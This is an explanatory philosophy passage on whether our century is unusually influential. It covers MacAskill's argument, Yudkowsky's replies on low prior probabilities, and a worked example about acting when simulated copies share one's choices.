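The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument about periods of history. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a given amount of resources could do if someone spent it directly then, compared with other times. He doubts that our own time is the most influential, though some people think it is because we may soon cause or prevent a catastrophe that would affect everyone after us. He argues that if humanity has a long future, only a tiny fraction of people live at the most influential time, so we would need extremely strong evidence to believe that we are among them. He thinks a mistake in our reasoning is more likely.

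Yudkowsky had already answered an argument of this form. He considers someone who believes she is one of about 10,000 people who will make a major contribution to saving humanity's future. With 10¹¹ humans, the prior probability of this is one in ten million. But the prior probability of being one of those humans at all, among 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, was far lower. If she rejects her belief because it is improbable, she should also doubt that she lives on Earth. Yudkowsky also objects to putting oneself in a class of deluded people who think they are important, because one could then dismiss any evidence as part of the delusion.

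His answer shows that a low prior probability isn't decisive, but it doesn't show that we have enough evidence to overcome it. We can easily confirm that we live on Earth at an early date, but not that we are unusually able to affect the future. The strength of our evidence depends on how often people at ordinary times would have equally good reasons to think their own time was special. Suppose one century in 10,000 is highly influential, and people in such a century always see signs of it. If people in 1% of other centuries see similar signs, seeing them raises the probability that one's own century is influential to only about 1%. If people in just one in 100,000 other centuries see them, the probability rises to 91%.

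Yudkowsky also discusses the possibility that we are living in a simulation of the past. If simulated people have our experiences far more often than real people do, we probably have less influence than we seem to. Suppose there are 99 simulated copies of an agent and one real one, and they all choose alike. An act costs each of them 1, but only the real agent's act produces anything, a benefit of 1,000. An agent that considers only its own act has a 1% chance of being real, so it expects a benefit of 10 for a cost of 1. An agent that counts all the copies expects 1,000 for a total cost of 100. The second agent can be sure that the real agent will choose as it does, but its return is still 10 to 1 because the simulated copies also bear the cost.
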